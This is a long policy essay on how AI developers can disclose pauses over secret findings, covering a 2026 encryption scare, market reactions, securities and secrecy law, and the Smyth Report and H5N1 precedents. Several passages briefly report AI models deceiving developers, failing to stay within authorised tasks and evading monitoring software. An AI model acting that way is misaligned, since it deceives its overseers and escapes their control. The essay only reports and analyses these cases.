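That episode arose from an ordinary embargo, not government secrecy. Anthropic was briefing a few experts before publishing its research. The rumours lasted only days, but even a short silence can alarm outsiders who know about it.

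Two days later the government issued the two statements that Reuters could not reconcile, an urgent notice and a reassuring joint statement. The NSA wrote the notice and also signed the joint statement, so this can't have been a simple quarrel between agencies. *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026), a report in the trade publication IT Pro, nevertheless took the statements to mean that American security agencies could not agree.

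The two texts can be read as consistent. In the joint statement, the agencies addressed how soon an attack might come and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In its own notice, the NSA told the owners of sensitive government systems how soon to start replacing their encryption, which takes years. It warned them that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Its phrase "a significant threat" referred to the AI discoveries together with advances in quantum computing. A patient reader could work this out by comparing the documents, but few people read government notices that closely during a scare.

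Readers also could not tell which discoveries the agencies meant. Matishak and Martin noted that the warning might refer to the lattice paper Anthropic had published that Monday, although the NSA had mentioned several companies and left the lattice standards unchanged. Anthropic and OpenAI did not settle the question until 5 December. NIST (2026) added a statement on the evening of 3 December, giving the public three official texts to compare.

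Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptographer, told *Newsweek* that such a warning was "quite rare" and had surprised him (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Like a costly pause, a rare warning is informative, because an agency that seldom raises an alarm probably has a reason when it does. Other experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to replace theirs quickly (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

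People who had been briefed, or seemed to have been, then supplied some of the missing information. When someone asked Matthew Prince of Cloudflare whether AI had cracked the common 2,048-bit form of RSA, he answered, "There are things worse than that," and later deleted the reply. A few hours after his first posts, he wrote "We're not doomed," according to Torpey (2026) in *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning*.

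Specialists who read the same document disagreed about it. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography code for the Go programming language, concluded from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi objected that the NSA had dropped one of those curves from its approved list years before, so its absence was not news.

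On 5 December the government and the two companies issued coordinated statements to calm the public. The White House circulated the companies' text together with a statement from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. "People don't need to hoard food. The world is not ending," a US official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*. People who distrusted the government had no way to check either the warning or the official's reassurance.

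Sabin (2026), in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*, saw this as part of a pattern. In October, bugs in PHP, a programming language many websites use, had started a panic about the internet going dark but turned out to be much harder to exploit than early warnings suggested. She worried that the next warning might be as serious as it sounded and that fewer people would believe it.

The worked example shows how that could happen. If repeated scares led people to think that developers pause in 30% of harmless cases rather than 10%, an unexplained pause would raise their belief to only about 12% instead of 30%. Sabin gave no survey or other measurement showing that trust has fallen. The discoveries behind the December warning were real, so it was not a false alarm in the usual sense, but people who remember being told to fill water jugs may not make that distinction.

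### What the markets made of it

Bitcoin depends on elliptic curves, so it was an obvious thing to sell. After Prince's posts on the evening of 2 December, bitcoin's price fell as much as 14%, from about $59,300 to about $50,900 the next morning. The whole cryptocurrency market lost about $200 billion in 24 hours. By early on 5 December bitcoin had dropped below $41,000, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026).

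The coordinated statements came out later that day. Two days afterwards, Tangermann (2026) wrote in *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography* that the companies' statement had done little to stop the losses. But he put the price at about $46,500, well above the earlier low. If both figures are right, bitcoin had partly recovered, though perhaps not because of the statements.

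Bitcoin's price is a poor measure of how dangerous people thought the secret finding was. The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026) reported that the price had been falling since September and that traders were also worried about interest rates. Torpey adds that more than $2 billion of bets made with borrowed money were closed out, which may have forced some traders to sell regardless of what they believed.

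Unlike banks, bitcoin also has no central authority that can order its users to change their encryption. Standard Chartered halved its 2027 forecast for the currency to $100,000 for this reason. *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Gautam Chhugani, an analyst at Bernstein, calling the price "a prediction market" on whether bitcoin's developers would finish their upgrade before quantum computers arrived. An investor could sell because the upgrade looked slow, without thinking that anyone had a working attack.

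Other investors made money on 3 December, when Cloudflare's shares rose more than 10%. Anthropic, which had gone public a few weeks earlier, rose more than 5% to a record high, Tangermann (2026) reported in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*.

These gains matter to the signalling argument because a warning that raises the sender's share price is not a costly signal. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argued in September that when AI insiders warn of extinction, they are presenting their work as supremely important and worth enormous investment. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in the *New York Times* on 5 December that the companies profit from AI panics. Parekh, who summarises her essay, notes that Anthropic's chief executive called for more regulation on the morning of 30 November, before the lattice paper came out, and that the company's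 stock jumped. He is still inclined to disagree with her conclusion.

Tufekci's objection is stronger against the public warnings than against the pauses. A company that stops work without telling anyone gets no publicity for it, and the pause reportedly delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. Although the companies may also have wanted to keep the NSA's goodwill, their secret pauses are better evidence of real concern than anything they said in December. The public could weigh this evidence only because reporters found out about the pauses.

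### Two models withheld for public reasons

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public, and it explained why. *The Zero-Day Monster*, an article in the AI Central newsletter, reports that the model had found thousands of unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Mythos also consistently turned flaws into working attacks by itself on tests where an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had almost never succeeded.

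Anthropic gave access to its model to twelve partner organisations and about forty other groups responsible for critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The partners included Google and Microsoft, which sell competing AI products and had no obvious reason to exaggerate what the model could do. Partners could try the model, and software maintainers could examine the bugs it reported. Outsiders were therefore much closer to having evidence they could check than they had been in December, although Anthropic had not released the model to the public.

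The explanation did not prevent alarm. News of the model had already leaked in March through a badly configured website system, and senior officials held emergency meetings with technology and banking executives. Shares in five cybersecurity companies fell between 5% and 11% after the announcement, whereas cybersecurity shares rose in December. Investors may have seen Mythos as a competitor to those companies and the December warning as a source of new customers. In the spring, people were at least reacting to a stated danger, and the organisations best able to fix the flaws had the tool that found them.

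OpenAI gave a different kind of reason that autumn. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

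Outsiders mostly had to take OpenAI's word for this, but they had a reason to believe it. A company whose model was behaving well would be unlikely to claim that the model deceives people, because the claim might put customers off its other products. Companies rarely give an embarrassing reason for a harmless pause, so such a reason can be persuasive even without published test results. A company can also give it without revealing anything an attacker could use.

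Neither case exactly matches the cryptography pause. Anthropic and OpenAI were withholding finished models, whose absence customers would have noticed, whereas few people outside a company notice when a research project stops. Users of GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessors had nothing to repair. But in December the owners of millions of systems were being told to replace their encryption, and had to decide how much to spend and how fast to move without knowing which algorithms were weak.

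## What a developer under secrecy may still say

A developer that has paused work over a secret finding still has to answer questions. Users want to know whether they are at risk, and investors want to know what the pause will cost. Regulators ask whether the company has broken any rules, and its own engineers ask why they have to stop. Different laws govern these conversations, and sometimes one law requires the developer to disclose what another forbids it to reveal.

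### Users and the public

The closest precedent involves Twitter. The FBI can demand customer records from communications companies through national security letters, and the government can make them assist with surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Companies generally may not reveal that they have received such demands. In April 2014 Twitter sent the FBI a draft "transparency report" giving the number of letters and FISA orders it had received in the second half of 2013, and asked which parts it could not lawfully publish. The FBI replied in September that the figures were classified, and Twitter sued the next month.

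The government treated all such totals as classified until 2014. After Edward Snowden's leaks, it let companies publish broad ranges, and Congress wrote the ranges into law in 2015. The ranges start at zero, and the narrowest is 100 wide. Under one option, a company that had received four FISA orders and no letters would report "0 to 499" letters. Twitter wanted to use narrower ranges and to say "zero" where that was true.

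In *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023), all three judges on the Ninth Circuit panel sided with the government. They applied strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction on speech is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Nobody disputed that national security was a compelling interest. The judges accepted that exact figures on national-security requests would show adversaries which services the government was watching and when its attention shifted, and that other companies would then publish their own figures, revealing more.

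The court relied mainly on classified declarations that Twitter never saw. The company's lead lawyer had passed a background investigation, but the government still refused to show him the evidence, arguing that helping a private plaintiff serves no governmental function, and the judges upheld the refusal. A developer that challenged a secrecy decision might therefore have to argue against evidence it could not read, even if it hired a lawyer with a clearance. It might also wait years, since the ruling came almost nine years after Twitter submitted its draft. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

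The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, called the ruling "a new low in judicial deference". It feared that the government would use the decision to silence other companies drawn into investigations against their will. One judge would have deferred even more, because he thought the FBI's unclassified declaration was enough by itself.

But part of the court's reasoning would help an AI developer. The judges denied Twitter the special safeguards that apply to censorship schemes, such as a rule that the censor must be the one to go to court, because the company was "restrained only in speaking about information it received from the government". They contrasted this with *Butterworth v. Smith* (1990), in which Florida had forbidden a grand jury witness to reveal his own testimony. The Supreme Court ruled that Florida could not enforce that ban after the grand jury's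 term ended, because the witness had acquired the information on his own. Florida could still stop him from revealing what another witness had said.

A company that tests its own model obtains the results itself, whereas the NSA's opinion of those results and its request to stop work come from the government. A developer could therefore have a stronger constitutional right to publish the flaw its model found than to publish what the NSA said about it. That would be odd, because the flaw is much more dangerous to disclose.

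Twitter was also under statutory duties to keep the demands secret. No published statute imposes a similar duty on an AI company that the NSA asks to pause. The company can probably repeat what it was told unless the request is classified or the company has promised confidentiality, for instance in a testing agreement.

The FBI was willing to let Twitter describe the demands in words, for example by telling its users that only an "infinitesimally small percentage" of them were affected. An AI developer might likewise be able to say that a danger was serious, or that it affected few people, even if it could not give a figure.

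### Investors

Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed for a stock market listing, the same month it reportedly began holding back its cryptography research. A third revision of the filing, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 17 November. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning would be equally true whether or not the company had stopped any research. The *New York Times* still reported the pause as news in December, so the filing presumably did not describe it plainly.

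If officials had formally classified the finding, a rule from 1968 would have applied. The eCFR's *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy* bars a company from including classified information in a prospectus or anything else it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for a share offering. The company must first show the material to the agency concerned, then file a written statement from that agency that the information is classified or that a decision is pending. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy* applies the same ban to the reports companies file after listing.

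Investors could therefore learn more from formal classification than from an informal request. If a prospectus included an agency's statement, they would know that the company held a secret, though not what it was. A company that had only agreed to a request would have no such statement to file. The rule also covers only information classified under an executive order, so as worded it would not apply to a patent secrecy order or, apparently, to nuclear information that is secret under the Atomic Energy Act.

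Without a classification decision, the company has to work out what ordinary securities law requires. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not break the main anti-fraud rule, but half-truths can. The law is stricter about the document that accompanies a new share offering, because investors can also sue if it omits required facts.

Lists of risks are especially prone to half-truths. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for allegedly warning of possible security problems without saying that it had already found one. A developer would run a similar risk if it told investors that officials might one day restrict its research when it had already stopped some of it at their request. The developer could plausibly reply that a single research team was too small to affect the share price, but the answer would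 depend on how important investors thought the research was to the company's future.

The government can also grant companies a narrow exemption from some securities duties on national security grounds. Under section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act (*15 USC 78m*), an agency head with presidential authority can give a company a specific written directive that suspends its duties to keep accurate books and maintain internal accounting controls, for acts done in cooperation with the agency. The directive must state the facts that justify it, and it expires after a year unless the agency renews it. The company must still file its annual and quarterly reports and may not mislead investors. Each October the agency must send the intelligence committees in Congress a summary of its directives.

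This exemption dates from the *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977*, which required honest bookkeeping to expose bribery. Without the exemption, a company helping with a secret project might have broken the law by keeping the project out of its ledgers or hiding it from its accountants. In May 2006 President George W. Bush gave the director of national intelligence the power to issue these directives. An AI developer might use one to conceal how much computing power a small codebreaking team consumed, but not to justify giving shareholders a false reason for a product delay.

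### Regulators

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and, when they deploy a new model, a report summarising their assessment of its catastrophic risks. A pause triggers neither duty, and a developer does not have to publish a report on a model it never releases.

Developers also have to report privately to the state's Office of Emergency Services, sending regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and reporting any "critical safety incident" within 15 days. One example is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A model finding a weakness in a cipher would probably not count. The state exempts these reports from public records requests, so the public might learn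 little from them.

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The information does not have to be classified, so a developer could redact it after an informal request from the NSA. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer may leave out the reason for a pause, but would take a legal risk by inventing a commercial reason.

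New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Legislators brought its final text close to California's, so New York will probably treat redactions similarly. If the details of an incident are classified, federal secrecy law overrides both state laws. State officials would get a report without the part that explained the danger, unless federal officials gave them access.

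The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act does not generally cover research on a model before it reaches the market, so a developer could pause an early project without having to tell the Office. But it might have to report a danger it found in a model that Europeans were already using.

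Under an EU code of practice that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, companies give the AI Office a report on each model. They may redact the report only where national security laws that apply to them require it. They publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and can leave out commercially sensitive material. An NSA request is not a law, so a company that withheld information at the agency's request would have a weaker defence before European regulators than one under a formal order. The regulators can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company facing a fine might have to ask the US government either for permission to explain itself or for an order forbidding it to.

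### Courts

Suppose a customer pays for a model, the developer refuses to deliver it, and the customer sues for breach of contract. The developer's best defence is the secret finding. The government can keep that finding out of court by claiming the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The privilege belongs to the government, so the developer cannot claim or waive it.

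The Supreme Court set out the modern rules for the state secrets privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after a bomber carrying secret equipment crashed and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The Air Force refused to hand over the accident report, and the Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and revealed little or nothing about the secret equipment. A developer's safety logs could likewise be withheld if an official overstated how sensitive they were and the judge did not read them.

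The privilege can affect disputes between private companies. In *Crater v. Lucent*, Crater's inventors accused the telecommunications company Lucent of misusing their device for joining fibre-optic cables under water. The government intervened to block evidence about whether and how it had used such devices. In 2005 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, upheld the privilege claim but found that the trial judge had dismissed Crater's trade secret and contract claims too early, before working out exactly what secrets Crater said it owned. The inventors knew how their own device worked, but they could not get the evidence they needed from Lucent.

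An AI developer that sued a rival for stealing a secret method could face the same problem. It might do better as a defendant, because courts sometimes dismiss a claim when the privilege deprives the defendant of a valid defence. A customer suing the developer would then lose a case it might have deserved to win. When both the claim and the defence depend on secrets, the court can leave both sides where they stood when the suit began, as the Supreme Court did in *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute between the government and its contractors over the Navy's cancellation of a stealth aircraft.

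In the Twitter case, the Attorney General also claimed the privilege, but the appeals court did not need to rule on it because the company had no right to the classified evidence.

### Staff

A developer's own staff may already know the secret. According to a Reuters source quoted by Geo News, non-American cryptographers could be forbidden to read their own work if it is classified. US rules normally reserve security clearances for citizens, with limited exceptions for foreigners who have special expertise. A foreign researcher would still remember the method after the company locked away the notes, and one who felt badly treated might go home and continue the work there, which would defeat the purpose of the rule. According to the same sources, AI researchers and cryptographers have already voiced frustration at the pause.

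Staff who get clearances may have to promise to seek official approval before they publish, and the Supreme Court's decision against the former CIA officer Frank Snepp still supports the government's right to enforce such promises. People with access to the most tightly controlled intelligence must submit related writing for review even after they leave the job. In 2021 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a challenge by former officials who argued that the review systems were too vague and too slow.

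The rules can also bind people who have never worked for the government. The Justice Department's regulations in the eCFR apply to contractors' staff and other outsiders whom the department entrusts with classified information. An engineer who accepted a clearance to work on one cryptographic problem might need permission years later to publish an AI safety article that touched on the same subject.

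California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. They may report a specific and substantial danger to public safety to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager who can investigate it, and the company may not use a contract to stop them. But state law cannot authorise anyone to disclose classified information, so an employee with classified evidence would need to find a federal official who has both a clearance and a need to know.

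Federal law lets employees of intelligence agencies and their contractors take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The complaint can then go to the intelligence committees in Congress. This procedure suits an AI developer's staff poorly. A company that only lends the government a model for testing may not count as a contractor. The concern must also relate to an intelligence activity, and a complaint that executives are ignoring evidence of a deceptive model is about the company instead.

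Employees of listed companies have further protection if they report suspected fraud against investors, but it would not allow them to attach classified logs to the complaint. None of these laws protects someone who gives classified evidence to a journalist.

### Announcing the pause without the reason

Supporters of classification can answer much of this by pointing out that a developer can usually still say it has stopped work, even if the finding is secret. A judge would need a strong reason to uphold a ban on announcing the halt. Anthropic and OpenAI went further in their joint statement by disclosing that the weaknesses existed.

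The government could forbid even that announcement if the company learned of the danger only from a classified government test, because announcing the pause would reveal the result. It could also do so if the request to stop is itself classified, although the company could then perhaps announce the pause without mentioning the request. Classification rules already let an agency refuse to confirm or deny that records exist if their existence is classified. Officials could make a similar argument about a pause in a field so small that stopping work would identify the discovery.

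The argument that defeated Twitter could also apply here. One announcement might reveal little, but if every developer announced its pauses by subject and date, a foreign intelligence service could work out where American models were making progress. A court that accepted this argument might allow a company to say it had paused "some research" during the year, but not which research or when.

A developer might try to prepare for such a ban by stating every month that it had not paused any work at a government's request, and dropping the statement when it stopped being true. Internet companies have used this method, known as a warrant canary, to hint at secret surveillance orders. Judges might well treat the missing statement as a disclosure. But the government would have a harder time forcing the company to keep publishing a false statement, because the First Amendment also limits the government's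 power to compel speech.

As far as outsiders can tell, each of the three companies that reportedly paused cryptography research in 2026 could have announced the pause in the autumn without giving a reason.

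## Publishing the warning without the dangerous detail

A developer that wants to do more than announce a pause could publish what it found and withhold only the part that would help an attacker. People have tried this before, for example with the atomic bomb in 1945 and two papers on bird flu in 2011 and 2012.

### The official report on the atomic bomb

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released a technical history of the Manhattan Project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The project's leaders had begun planning the history in 1944.

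The historian Wellerstein (2017), in an essay also called *The Smyth Report*, argues that the scientists and the army had different reasons for releasing the report. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of the country's wartime research, thought citizens needed some basic facts to make sensible decisions about atomic energy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted a clear limit on what its 500,000 or so workers could say. They could discuss anything in the report, but could face prosecution under the Espionage Act for going further. When Groves had earlier tried to stop local newspapers from printing anything about the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, he found that reporters dug up a great deal if they were told nothing but were usually content with a little information.

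Groves, Smyth and the physicist Richard Tolman wrote rules for what Smyth's report could include in the spring of 1945. Smyth could include a fact if people already knew it, if they could deduce it, or if it had "no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs". By the end of July they had narrowed the second test to facts that people would "surely" deduce.

According to Wellerstein's *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012), Groves had Smyth take out the design work on the weapon, the metallurgy and much of the chemistry, which left mostly basic physics. Groves argued that an average scientist would struggle to do the metallurgy and chemistry without materials he could not get. Publishing them would therefore have given a foreign scientist something he was unlikely to find out for himself. Groves also asked for more names in the report, because scientists who felt overlooked might give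 away secrets while claiming credit.

The chapter on gaseous diffusion, a way of enriching uranium, shows how fine the division was. Smyth explained the principle and some simple calculations. He left out how to make the barriers the process needs and the fact that engineers had coated the plant's insides with nickel to stop the gas from corroding them.

Some officials feared that publishing the report would help the Soviet Union, and the British agreed only under pressure. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) quotes a first-person account, apparently by Secretary of War Henry Stimson, whose author was "much influenced" by Groves's support for releasing the report. On 9 August, President Truman made the final decision to publish and said he regretted having to make such decisions.

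The argument continued after publication. Groves and his colleagues insisted that the report revealed nothing important, while some scientists close to the project thought it revealed a great deal. The physicist Leo Szilard criticised it publicly from September, though Wellerstein thinks he did so mainly to attack Groves. The report probably gave the Soviet Union little it needed, since Hiroshima had already shown that a bomb was possible and Klaus Fuchs had passed on a description of the plutonium design. But the report may have helped Soviet scientists confirm that their spies' information was genuine.

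The report also misled its readers. It gave two paragraphs to Hanford, which had consumed a fifth of the project's resources. Wellerstein cites a dissertation by Rebecca Press Schwartz, who argued that security rules and Smyth's own interests made the report a story about physicists, which later historians repeated. Smyth did not mark most of his omissions, and the chemists and engineers who could have corrected the picture risked prosecution if they gave details. An AI developer that publishes part of a finding could avoid some of this distortion by stating what kind of material it has left out.

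Officials set no date for releasing the rest. Groves appointed a committee on declassification in November 1945, when he realised that Congress would not quickly take over the problem. Some methods of extracting plutonium from reactor fuel stayed secret until the 1960s, and parts of the barrier technology are still classified.

### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but has killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin each altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people in flu research. Before their experiments, nobody knew whether H5N1 could spread through the air between mammals.

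The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, to review the H5N1 papers before *Science* and *Nature* published them. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) announced on 20 December that the board recommended publishing the general conclusions but not the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government agreed and passed the recommendation to the researchers and journals as a nonbinding request. The board's members later called their advice unprecedented in the life sciences, in an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

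Defenders needed some of the missing details. A laboratory testing samples from infected birds could watch for the dangerous mutations only if it knew which ones they were. The government promised to create a secure way to share the details with people who had a legitimate need for them. Both journals agreed in principle to remove the details from the papers on that condition, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*.

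The government had no such system. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and shortened papers under tight security and tried to design one. They could not agree on who should qualify for the details, which organisation should decide, or how laboratories in many countries would keep them confidential. Some also doubted that the cuts would achieve much, because the methods were standard and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. The group agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers, given how urgently health agencies needed the information.

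The board changed its advice at the end of March, after reading revised papers, questioning the researchers and receiving a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and a vote of twelve to six to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after some scientific corrections. The journals published the two papers in May and June.

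The board had also changed its mind about the danger, so its reversal doesn't necessarily mean that redaction failed. The majority now thought the mutations did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They said Fouchier's paper should leave out any details that would let someone build such a virus. If they had still thought the papers as dangerous as they had in December, they might have kept to their first recommendation, even though sharing the details was awkward.

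To the six dissenters, Fouchier's altered viruses seemed as lethal as the original. They also doubted that health agencies could use the mutations soon, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it had spread. If they were right, full publication was less useful to the world than the majority hoped. Both groups still wanted the government to create a way to share sensitive results with people who needed them.

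The board's published reasons are useful to anyone designing a similar review of AI findings. Readers could learn that a third of the voting members disagreed, and why, without learning any of the mutations. A panel whose members can dissent in public is also more convincing when it agrees, because outsiders have some reason to think members would object to a weak claim.

### A pause with a public explanation

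On 20 January 2012 the two flu research teams and other scientists in the field also announced a 60-day pause, during which they would not try to make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals or experiment with the strains that already did. They wrote in a letter, quoted in CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, that governments and organisations needed time to find solutions, and they proposed an international forum to discuss the work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and other US agencies that conducted or funded such research said they would observe the pause too.

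Outsiders therefore knew who had stopped work, on which experiments, why, and for how long. None of this helped anyone make the virus. The pause lasted about a year, until January 2013. According to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends*, the scientists declared that the pause had met its aims in some countries and was close to meeting them in others.

A letter like this from the companies that reportedly paused cryptography research in 2026 would have given away more. By January 2012, everyone interested in H5N1 already knew the main conclusion, whereas if the companies had announced their pause in October, they would have revealed for the first time that there was something to find.

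### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government also objected to Fouchier's paper. The debate in the United States took the government by surprise, and officials saw an export licence as the only legal tool they had, according to slides published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2021). Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012, which allowed *Science* to publish.

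Erasmus Medical Center challenged the requirement on principle. In September 2013 judges in Haarlem ruled for the government, finding that publishing without a permit would have broken European rules against the spread of biological weapons. Fouchier was "stunned" by the verdict, according to DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013). The ruling meant that similar studies in the Netherlands would need permits too, until an Amsterdam appeal court annulled it in 2015, finding that the lower court had not been entitled to give a judgment. Like Daniel Bernstein's encryption case in the United States, the dispute ended without a lasting answer on whether the government could require a licence to publish.

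Fouchier needed a Dutch licence even though the American board had already recommended communicating his findings. An AI developer with laboratories in several countries might agree with the NSA on what to publish, then find that another government also wanted to approve the text.

### Legislators who have seen more

Someone with access to secret evidence can also describe it to the public in general terms. Members of Congress are an obvious choice because voters elect them and some receive classified information.

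Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release in the spring of 2026 but showed it to the House Homeland Security Committee in a closed meeting. An aide told CyberScoop that the meeting included a live demonstration, and the committee's Democrats also asked for a classified briefing. In April, Anthropic and OpenAI gave classified briefings to House committee staff, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). A committee aide told Axios that the briefings covered recent models and what they meant for the security of critical infrastructure. The public learned the subject of the meetings but very little about the evidence.

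Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was much more specific, telling a hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

Nobody at the hearing was in a position to confirm Warner's account. The Senate Banking Committee's page for the session, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses, from a technology trade association, two think tanks and the AI Now Institute. Later that month an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a milder account, reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said Mythos had identified weaknesses in highly secure systems within hours during a test, but that this did not mean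 it had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* noted that no agency had publicly confirmed Warner's version and that nobody had disclosed which systems were involved.

Finding a weakness is very different from breaking in, and outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Warner was passing on what Rudd had told him, and he may have repeated it exactly or left out a qualification. The public record does not show that he had examined the test results himself.

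It would be better if the people who examined the evidence agreed on a written summary and signed it, as the flu board's members did. Legislators could then ask them about it in private and tell the public whether the summary was fair.

### When the division works

Publishing a conclusion without its method works only if an attacker needs the method and someone the public trusts can check the conclusion. These cases suggest two further conditions. Defenders who need the method to act must have a way to get it, and whoever withholds it must name a date or event that will trigger its release.

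The Smyth Report was not enough for an attacker, who still had to build enormous factories. Redaction failed for the flu papers in large part because there was no way to share the withheld details. The evidence for setting a date is weaker, since nobody set one for the withheld material in either case. The main argument for it is that officials find it safer to keep a secret than to release it, as they did with wartime patents.

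Evidence that a model has misbehaved is usually of little use to an attacker, so a company could publish most of its logs immediately. Outside reviewers could read the complete logs to check that the published sample was representative. The company might have to hold back working attack code, or a trick for evading monitoring software that other companies still use, until those companies had fixed the problem.

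A developer can usually publish a measured capability too. It could announce that novices using its model completed most of the steps needed to grow a lethal virus, without saying which steps the model had helped with. A board like the NSABB could check the test. The exceptions are results that are valuable in themselves, like the 1940 figure for graphite, and results that identify a vulnerable target. Warner's claim would have been far more useful to a foreign intelligence service if he had named the systems.

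A broken cipher is the hardest case, because naming it tells attackers what to target, but withholding the name leaves defenders guessing what to replace first. Google's researchers could safely name the elliptic curves that their quantum attack would break, because an attacker would also need a machine that nobody has built. Attackers would not face that obstacle if the attack ran on ordinary computers.

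For a cipher like that, it may work better to tell different people different amounts than to publish one shortened account. The companies that maintain browsers and issue website certificates could learn the name of the cipher and how much time they have, while everyone else learns only which algorithms to adopt. The WHO meeting failed to set up this kind of sharing system, but it should be easier here because a fairly small number of companies can protect a large share of web traffic. Each person told still makes the secret less secure, as Matthew Prince's hints about his briefing showed.

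A release date is also difficult to choose. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI gave no date for releasing their methods. They could promise to publish once the main browsers and certificate authorities stop accepting the weak algorithms, or earlier if someone else publishes first. But no date would be safe for encrypted messages that adversaries have already recorded.

A developer can normally publish its conclusion that work should stop, but without the reason, outsiders have nothing to check. A reviewer who had read the secret reason could at least confirm that it existed and that the pause was a sensible response. The developer could also copy the flu researchers by stating which kind of work it had stopped and how long the pause would last. When that period ended, it would have to resume the work or tell the public that it still thought the work too dangerous.
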